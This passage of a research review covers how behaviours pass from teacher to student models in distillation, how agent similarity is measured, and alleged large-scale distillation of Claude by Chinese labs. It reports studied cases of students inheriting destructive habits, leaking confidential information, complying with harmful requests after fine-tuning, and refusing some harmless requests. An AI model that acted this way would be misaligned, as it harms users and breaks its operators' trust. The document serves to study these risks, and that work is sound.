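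Dang and colleagues also trained a Qwen student on the Llama teacher's plans. Its destructive rate rose from 16.2% to an average of 25.5%, but one of the three runs ended at 3.6%. The average increase of 9.3 points is smaller than the 15.2 points that the random control produced in Llama. The team didn't run a matched control for Qwen or test this student over several turns. These results don't establish that the habit passed to an unrelated model.

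Number sequences usually pass little of a teacher's trait to an unrelated student model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, a Llama student trained on a Qwen teacher's numbers named the cat in only a few percent of its answers. Tang and colleagues found weak transfer between two model families. Among students that beat every control, the median increase was 2.5 points across families, compared with 35.3 points when teacher and student were the same Pythia model.

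A student can pick up its teacher's attitude to risk from correct answers to science and reasoning questions. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept risks to people in order to reach a goal, and another to avoid them. Both copies then answered the same questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers. Students with different base models learned from these answers and then made decisions in unrelated workplace scenarios. A Granite student chose the safer option 51.5% of the time when trained on the cautious teacher's answers and 28.1% when trained on the risk-accepting teacher's answers.

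Every answer had passed a correctness check and both students had trained on the same questions, so neither a success filter nor missing tasks can explain the gap. Part of it came from about 2% of the tokens, where the two teachers would have chosen different words. When Tang and Yen left those tokens out of the loss, the Granite gap shrank from 23.5 to 9.5 points, while scores on the questions hardly changed. But the Granite students barely differed when their teachers were a pair of Mistral models.

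*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) provides evidence from a closed teacher, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which generated about 1,000 tool-use trajectories that included harmful steps, such as slowing down another program without permission. Llama 3.3 70B was then trained on several versions of this data and tested in a scenario where it could leak confidential information.

| Training data | Leaked information (%) |
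|---|---|
| None | 4.6 |
| Gemini, with harmful steps | 24.9 |
| Gemini, harmful steps removed | 24.6 |
| Gemini, harmless from the start | 15.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, harmless from the start | 11.0 |
| ToolACE, a public tool-use collection | 7.3 |

Removing the harmful steps made no difference, so the request for harmful behaviour must have affected the rest of each trajectory. But the leaking rate comes from many repetitions of one prompt, so other scenarios might give a different result. The students showed no scheming in a separate set of tests.

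A developer whose student model is unrelated to its closed teacher therefore has less reason to worry about signals hidden in numbers, but the student can still pick up tendencies from the teacher's text and probably from its tool calls. Even if nobody can inspect the teachers, developers could detect such a tendency by training two students on different teachers' answers to the same tasks and comparing them.

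### Harmless tasks and weaker refusals

In Dixit's experiment, even harmless trajectories increased leaking. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with harmful requests. They trained five models on demonstrations of harmless web or coding tasks, then tested them on separate harmless and harmful tasks. The table gives percentages before and after training for some of the models.

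| Model and field | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2.4 → 22.4 | 23.8 → 61.9 | 31.7 → 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3.0 → 7.3 | 14.3 → 57.1 | 3.2 → 12.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 71.8 → 71.8 | 43.4 → 66.1 | 15.2 → 2.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41.1 → 70.2 | 30.1 → 42.0 | 40.1 → 37.0 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash, code | 50.8 → 83.9 | 50.2 → 77.8 | 19.9 → 3.2 |

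Some of the additional harm reflects greater skill, since a model has to be able to use a website before it can misuse it. Greater skill doesn't explain Llama's coding results, because Llama didn't improve on harmless coding tasks. All five models trained on code refused less often than before, but two of the three models trained on web tasks refused slightly more often.

The trained models could still refuse. When Hahm and colleagues started each of Llama's responses with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task, but its success on harmless ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. The training had apparently made it more likely to begin with an action. These models were trained without examples of when to stop, as are students whose training data contains no impossible tasks.

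In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) suppressed refusals in a Qwen teacher and trained a student with the same base model on the teacher's answers to harmless questions. The student complied with 60% of harmful requests, compared with 6% for a student of the unmodified teacher. The experiment used ordinary text, without tools.

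### Copying a careful teacher

Students can pick up a careful teacher's refusals when the training data includes them. *AgentAlign* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) trained three students on a mixture of refusals of harmful tool-use requests, written by Claude 3.5 Haiku, and trajectories for harmless requests, most of them from Mistral-Large. On AgentHarm, a test of harmful agent tasks, the students' refusal rates rose from 0% to 79.5%, from 21.6% to 85.8% and from 52.8% to 88.6%. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 86.4%. The students also refused between 2.8% and 12.5% of harmless requests, which they had almost never done before the training.

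A few demonstrations of refusal may be enough to teach a student to avoid harmful actions. Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, trained a 9B student to operate a computer. After training on only successful trajectories, it avoided completing harmful actions in 6.7% of tests, against 5.0% for the untrained model. Training on a mixture of 2,740 trajectories, including 81 refusals, raised this to 66.3%. Without the refusals, the rate was 13.0%. The test doesn't distinguish a refusal from an accidental failure, but success on ordinary tasks stayed about the same, so the student hadn't simply become less capable.

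Tang and Yen's results suggest that students don't reliably learn caution from a teacher's ordinary answers alone. Training on a cautious teacher's answers made students avoid more harm in workplace decisions, but it didn't consistently make them refuse more harmful requests.

Directly imitating a careful teacher can still make a student less safe. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, trained three students on about 28,000 answers that OpenAI's o1-mini gave to harmful or misleading prompts in ten languages. On a separate test, o1-mini gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of prompts. After training, a small Gemma student's rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6%, and a Qwen student's from 5.7% to 8.3%. The change in the Llama student was too small to be reliable. About a third of o1-mini's answers discussed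 a sensitive subject carefully instead of refusing, and the students may have copied its willingness to discuss such subjects without its judgement about where to stop. Removing those answers from the training data reduced the rise in unsafe answers and in some cases reversed it.

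## Evidence from released models and from large-scale copying

A student model that picks up its teacher's default choices should resemble the teacher on the same tasks. Outsiders can therefore look for signs of imitation in released models without knowing their training data. But two models may also make identical tool calls because a task can be done in only one way, so a useful comparison has to exclude the steps that every successful model takes.

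### Required steps and optional habits

In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models from eight providers with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 150 customer-service tasks from τ-bench and τ²-bench. They devised one measure for tool calls and another for wording.

The measure for tool calls is *Action Graph Similarity* (AGS). For each task $t$, the team took the set of models that succeeded, $S_t$, and sorted the tools those models had used:

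$$\text{required}_t = \bigcap_{M \in S_t} \text{Tools}(M,t) \qquad \text{optional}_t = \bigcup_{M \in S_t} \text{Tools}(M,t) \setminus \text{required}_t$$

A tool is required if every successful model used it and optional if only some did. To cancel a flight, every model must call `cancel_reservation`, but some first call `get_reservation_details` to check the booking. Suppose only some of the successful models call `get_user_details`, so that it is optional too. If two models both check the booking but only one looks up the user, they agree on one optional tool out of two, or 50%.

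AGS averages this agreement with two other scores. One compares the order of calls, based on how often a model looks something up just before or just after changing it and how often it retries the same tool after an error. The other compares how models reuse tool outputs, based on how many calls depend on earlier results, how long the longest chain of dependent calls is, and how often one result feeds several later calls.

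Both scores use cosine similarity, which compares the proportions between numbers and ignores their overall size. A high reuse score is therefore easy to get, because the length of the longest chain is a whole number and outweighs the other two features, which are fractions. Suppose one model has a longest chain of 3, with 50% for the first feature and 20% for the last, and another has a longest chain of 2, with 90% and 50%. Their similarity is 96%, even though their habits differ considerably.

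*Response Pattern Similarity* (RPS) measures how similarly two agents word their messages. A language model sorts each agent's messages into five stages: checking the user's identity, asking for missing details, carrying out the task, asking for confirmation and reporting the result. A judge model then compares the two agents' messages within each stage they share. It gives an overall score from 1 (no similarity) to 5, based on vocabulary, structure and how well stated intentions match the tool calls that follow. RPS is the average of these scores.

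### Which models resemble Claude

The table shows some of the models' similarity to Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its thinking mode on. All columns except the last are percentages.

| Model | Optional tools | Order of calls | Reuse of outputs | AGS | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking off | 79.1 | 79.9 | 94.0 | 84.3 | 3.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81.0 | 74.4 | 93.7 | 83.0 | 3.85 |
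| Kimi-K2, thinking on | 82.6 | 70.8 | 94.7 | 82.7 | 3.65 |
| GLM-4.6 | 80.4 | 71.9 | 88.7 | 80.3 | 3.42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.9 | 74.6 | 88.0 | 79.5 | 3.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.3 | 72.5 | 85.0 | 78.6 | 3.05 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3 | 69.4 | 87.7 | 76.1 | 2.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.7 | 64.6 | 80.5 | 72.3 | 2.75 |

Among the models from other companies, Kimi-K2, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the closest to Sonnet 4.5. Its agreement with Sonnet 4.5 on optional tools was 1.6 points higher than that of Anthropic's own Opus 4.1. That lead means little, because changing only Kimi-K2's sampling temperature moved its score on this measure by 4.5 points in another test. It is safer to say that Kimi-K2 chose tools about as much like Sonnet 4.5 as Opus 4.1 did, but that its wording was less similar than Opus 4.1's.

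Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2 share some quite specific habits. When a customer wanted to exchange an item, both first searched for the customer by email address, while GPT-5 immediately searched by name and postcode. Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2 also wrote "Excellent!" and "Perfect!" when they made progress, although they had no instructions to be enthusiastic.

A three-way comparison shows where the resemblance holds. The table gives the pair's agreement on optional tools, in percent.

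| Outcome for the pair | Kimi-K2 and Claude | GPT-5 and Claude | Kimi-K2 and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeeded | 66.1 | 19.6 | 14.3 |
| Both failed | 35.5 | 25.8 | 38.7 |
| Mixed | 41.4 | 27.9 | 30.7 |

Each row adds up to 100%, so the comparison evidently counted only tools that one or two of the three models had used. Exactly one pair agrees on any such tool, so models with unrelated habits would average about 33%. Kimi-K2 and Claude agreed far more often than that when they succeeded but barely more when they failed, where Kimi-K2 agreed slightly more with GPT-5 than with Claude. The weak agreement in failed tasks matters because shared mistakes would be better evidence of copying than shared good practice. The order of calls does provide some evidence of this kind, since Kimi-K2 and Claude scored 82.9% on order in failed tasks, compared with 68.0% for GPT-5 and Claude.

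Yang and colleagues also compared pairs of models within and across families. The AGS was 87.2% for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 and 86.7% for two DeepSeek models, but 81.1% for DeepSeek-R1 and Sonnet 4.5, which come from different families. The same-family average is 5.9 points higher, but this difference rests on only three pairs. Another analysis of the same 50 tasks gives 82.1% for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which is 5.1 points lower than the first figure, so the measurement may vary by nearly as much as the difference between same-family and cross-family pairs.

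### Whether resemblance proves copying

The team tested the measures on a known case by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 200 of Sonnet 4.5's trajectories and checking whether it became more like Sonnet 4.5 or more like DeepSeek-R1, which was not used in the training. They also tried graph edit distance, a general measure that counts the changes needed to turn one sequence of calls into another.

| Measure | Similarity to Claude, before → after | Similarity to DeepSeek-R1, before → after |
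|---|---|---|
| AGS | 0.59 → 0.72 | 0.64 → 0.59 |
| Optional tools only | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.58 → 0.41 |
| RPS | 2.03 → 3.39 | 2.00 → 2.81 |
| Graph edit distance | 0.42 → 0.65 | 0.39 → 0.59 |

Only AGS rose when the student was compared with the teacher and fell when it was compared with the other model. The student's wording became more like that of both models, probably because training made its writing more fluent in general. A high RPS alone is therefore weak evidence of which model was the teacher. Agreement with Claude on optional tools, the easiest part of AGS to interpret, rose by only 5 points. The experiment involved one student, trained on trajectories from the same benchmark the team used to measure similarity.

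This shows that imitation can make models alike, but so can other things. Every model the team compared with both Claude and GPT-5 was closer to Claude, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek-R1 was closer to Claude by 7.7 points and Kimi-K2 by 5.8. Yet DeepSeek released R1 months before Sonnet 4.5 existed, so R1 can't have copied that model, though it might have learned from an earlier Claude. Some of Claude's habits, such as checking a booking before cancelling it, are also sensible enough that other developers might reward them independently. In its report on Kimi K2, Kimi Team (2025) credits large-scale synthetic agent data and RL in real and simulated environments.

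The harness can affect tool choice more than the model does. In a small test of 14 tasks, GPT-5 and Claude agreed on 21% of optional tools in a plain harness and 76% in OpenHands, which instructs models to combine actions and use efficient tools. If two companies train their models under similar instructions, the models could become similar without either learning from the other.

Similarity is therefore a reason to investigate a model's training, but it can't identify the teacher. Stronger evidence would be a shared habit that is useless, rare among other models and absent from earlier versions of the suspected student. Even then, both models might have learned it from a third. Providers have other evidence, because they can see who sends requests to their models.

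### Campaigns reported by Anthropic and US agencies

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude without permission. An exchange is one request and its reply, so a long trajectory can contain dozens. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes further campaigns by seven companies.

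| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | What the company sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days | Reasoning and grading; later, replies to users of coding harnesses |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May–July | Tool use, coding, data analysis and computer use; later, reasoning |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | Agentic coding and tool use |
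| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May–July | Agentic tasks, software engineering and long tasks |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million in 17 days | Reasoning, data cleaning and cybersecurity |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 in 20 days | Coding sessions and other conversations |
| SenseTime | – | no count | Users' exchanges with Claude |

Tool use and coding were prominent targets from the start. Moonshot and MiniMax, which sought both, accounted for about 99% of the exchanges in the February report. According to Anthropic, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. MiniMax apparently wanted the newest teacher, although in controlled experiments the strongest teacher often hasn't produced the best student.

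The September report also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and saved the replies, and that Xiaomi replayed its users' sessions. If so, their data would contain real users' requests, which most public collections lack.

Three US federal agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, made broader claims in September 2026. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), says that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, starting in late 2024 or earlier. According to the advisory, the targets included software engineering for Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax, agentic functions for DeepSeek, and both coding and agentic functions for StepFun.

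China dismissed the American claims, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), but the government's general response doesn't settle what any one company did. Moonshot's published account of Kimi K2 predates the accusations, and its emphasis on synthetic data doesn't establish which models produced that data.

Anthropic is well placed to count the requests it receives, but it has a commercial interest in the dispute and knows less about how the replies were used. Its counts also combine different uses. Anthropic reports that Zhipu used most of its roughly 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to clean text it had already collected. The number of new demonstrations is therefore at most the number of exchanges, and possibly far lower.

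Parts of the advisory are hard to reconcile with the release dates of the models it names. It states that DeepSeek used American models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those three models came out after that period. The advisory also dates R1 to early 2025, before any of the three were released. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models. The advisory also names Sonnet 4.5 among Moonshot's teachers, which fits Kimi-K2's similarity to Sonnet 4.5, but the only teacher it links to Kimi-K2 by name is GPT-4o.

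### How much the copied data matters

The NSA, CISA and FBI conclude from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that copying is the core of these companies' strategy. They add that copying considerably shortens development and lowers its cost. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data. Anthropic similarly argues that the companies' rapid progress depends in significant part on American models. Just Security concludes that China's apparent gains in efficiency did not come from engineering alone.

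Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open Olmo 3 model, disagreed on his site Interconnects soon after the February report. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter. For Moonshot and MiniMax he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's imitation data contained about 20 billion. Lambert accepted that so much data could meaningfully improve a model, but he didn't consider it a crucial factor in the companies' abilities. Using another model's outputs to train a better student is a research problem, and a company must still run RL on its own model's attempts.

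The September figures weaken the part of this argument that relies on small numbers, but not the part about RL. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks are about 80 times its February total. At Lambert's rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, at least 75 times as many as Olmo 3's imitation data.

Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives to open models*, from August, describes copied data as a way to start a model off in a new field. A company collects completions from a stronger model, trains on them and then faces a long process of filtering, further imitation and RL. He argues that the share of performance that comes from imitation has shrunk as RL has grown. He adds that the best teacher is often a smaller and unexpected model, so access to the strongest closed models may matter less than people assume.

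Millidge (2026) makes a similar but stronger case in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*. He argues that RL with checkable rewards produces the real jumps in ability, and that copied data mainly helps a model reach the point where it sometimes succeeds. He adds that other methods can replace even that help. DeepSeek trained a reasoning model from a base model by RL alone, though less efficiently. A company could also sample many attempts from its own model and train on the successful ones, or pay human experts, as American companies do. Millidge's company, Zyphra, trains on other models' outputs because they are much cheaper than people.

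Millidge says the real obstacles are getting varied training environments that models can't cheat and reliable checks on their answers. But a teacher can help with these too. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to develop RL environments, Zhipu used it to write tasks and score training data, and Xiaomi used it to reconstruct developers' working environments from transcripts. If those accounts are right, Claude could have contributed to the RL stage without any student imitating its trajectories. Lambert doubts that such use had much effect, because he considers models unreliable graders for RL and the strongest ones too expensive for the purpose.

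The two sides also disagree about whether Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest generally available model at the time, affected Kimi K3. The advisory states that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3, while Lambert thinks Fable 5 came too late to have affected it. Anthropic's September report mentions one copying campaign involving Fable, which Zhipu attempted and then abandoned. Moonshot could have obtained the data elsewhere, but that possibility isn't enough to support the advisory's claim.

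Some of the disagreement comes from confusing whether demonstrations are needed to start RL with how much they add to the final score. A small set may be needed and still add little. The missing evidence is a comparison between two versions of one released model, trained with and without the copied data. The closest substitute is Anthropic's statement that, in its own research, distillation significantly improved tool use, coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the companies had collected. Anthropic gives no figures, and the result would show what such data can do, but not what Alibaba or Moonshot gained from it.

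Sokhansanj's *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026) argues that governments should establish how much distillation contributes to the threat before imposing new restrictions. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback, worse for independent companies than for large ones with their own data.

### Permitted teachers

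Training on another model's outputs is also routine and lawful. Anthropic acknowledges that frontier companies distil their own models into smaller and cheaper ones. Interconnects says this is why the smaller Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, and that frontier companies keep some models internal to generate data. The Olmo 3 team spent millions of GPU-hours on synthetic data. Many public tool-use collections rely on open-weight models as teachers.

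Inkling, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines Lab, is a commercial example. The company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives its release date as 15 July 2026 and lists agents and tool use among its intended uses. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the company trained the base model independently, then used synthetic data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 for the first stage of imitation. The newsletter weijinresearch gives the same account in *Thinking Machine Lab's Inkling Model Targets Trust and Flexibility in Open-Source AI* and describes Kimi K2.5 as one of several open-weight teachers. Both are secondary sources. Thinking Machines' *Training Data Documentation* confirms that the company generates and uses synthetic data, but this doesn't confirm that Kimi K2.5 was a teacher.

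Sequoia Capital notes that the terms for GPT and Claude prohibit using their outputs in this way, whereas Kimi's weights are open. An American company can therefore train a model on the outputs of a Chinese model that may itself have been trained on an American model's outputs. This makes similarity between models even harder to interpret. If Inkling turned out to share Claude's optional habits, it might have acquired them through Kimi, without its developers ever recording Claude's outputs.

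Open weights also have technical advantages. A developer can run the teacher as often as its hardware allows, read its reasoning and obtain the token probabilities that some on-policy methods need. A company that wants to correct its student's own attempts may find a somewhat weaker open teacher more useful than a stronger closed one.

### A sudden fall in supply

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99%. If the figure is right, this is close to a natural experiment, because the supply of data fell while much else stayed the same. Later models from the companies that relied on Claude could show how much the data had helped.

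The figure covers only reasoning tokens. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer of them, which is the same reduction expressed as a ratio. The teacher's tool calls and the tools' replies could still be visible, and Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects.

Researchers disagree about how much missing reasoning would hurt a student. Lambert thinks data from these models would be very hard to train on without it. But students have improved greatly at command-line tasks after training on trajectories from a teacher with its thinking mode off. If Lambert is right, the October defences should greatly affect models whose developers started collecting data afterwards.

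Researchers would need to compare companies as well as dates to detect that effect. If copying was central, models from companies that had depended on Claude should improve more slowly after the change than models from other companies. The slowdown should be greatest in the skills the campaigns targeted, such as long coding tasks, and smaller in fields where other good teacher models are available. New models should also stop acquiring the optional habits of Claude versions released after October. If progress continued at the same rate in all these skills with no new source of demonstrations, that would support Lambert and Millidge's view.

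Timing complicates the test because Alibaba's reported campaign ran from May to July, so a model released in early 2027 could still have been trained on data from it. Companies can also switch to another teacher model, which would hide the effect of losing Claude without showing that teachers don't matter. Changes in chip supply or the amount of RL could also speed up or slow down the same models' progress.

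A 99% cut would still leave about 1.5 million of the 151 million exchanges, which might be enough, since Lambert puts a typical imitation set at around a million prompts. One trajectory can use up many exchanges, so these numbers aren't directly comparable, but Alibaba may have collected much more than it could use. If it did, steady scores after the cut would show that the extra data was unnecessary, but they wouldn't show that the model could do without imitation.

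The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend, as a defence, that providers subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers to make the data less useful for training. This would make the natural experiment harder to interpret, since a student might do worse because its demonstrations were bad rather than too few. It could also affect customers whom the provider wrongly suspected.

### Open and closed models on new tasks

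If open-weight models owe much of their skill to imitation, they should come close to closed models on familiar kinds of task and fall further behind on new ones, which their teachers' trajectories don't cover. Lambert gives the example of CritPt, a benchmark of physics problems on which American companies' models are far ahead. He expects copied data to be especially useful there as a starting point. But CritPt doesn't measure how well the same models adapt to unfamiliar tools.

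Familiar agent benchmarks are also biased, because developers can build training tasks that resemble them. Kimi Team reports 66.1 on τ²-bench and 65.8 on SWE-bench Verified for Kimi K2, which were strong results at the time for an open model without a thinking mode. Interconnects suggests that Chinese companies' approach to benchmarks makes their models look somewhat closer to the frontier than they are. A model trained by imitation or RL could therefore do worse on new tasks because its developers had concentrated on the old ones.

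Developers of open and closed models also differ in resources. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that many of the most notable innovations have come from the companies with the most computing power, and that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does. A company with more computing power can train a larger model and run RL in more environments, and both could help with unfamiliar tasks. Open models mostly come from companies with less computing power, so a simple comparison between open and closed models mixes the effects of imitation with those of size, RL and staff.

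Changing the interface of a familiar benchmark would give a cleaner comparison. Researchers could run Kimi, GLM, Qwen, Claude and GPT models on τ²-bench with its original tool names, with synonyms, and with tools that behave differently. The underlying tasks would stay the same, so differences in general ability would affect all three versions. Scores should drop more for models that had learned Claude's habits with particular tools than for models of similar strength that hadn't. But RL can also create shortcuts, so even a large drop would show only that a model depended on familiar tools, not why. To find the cause, researchers would need to compare two versions of one open model that differed only in whether they had trained on the teacher's trajectories.
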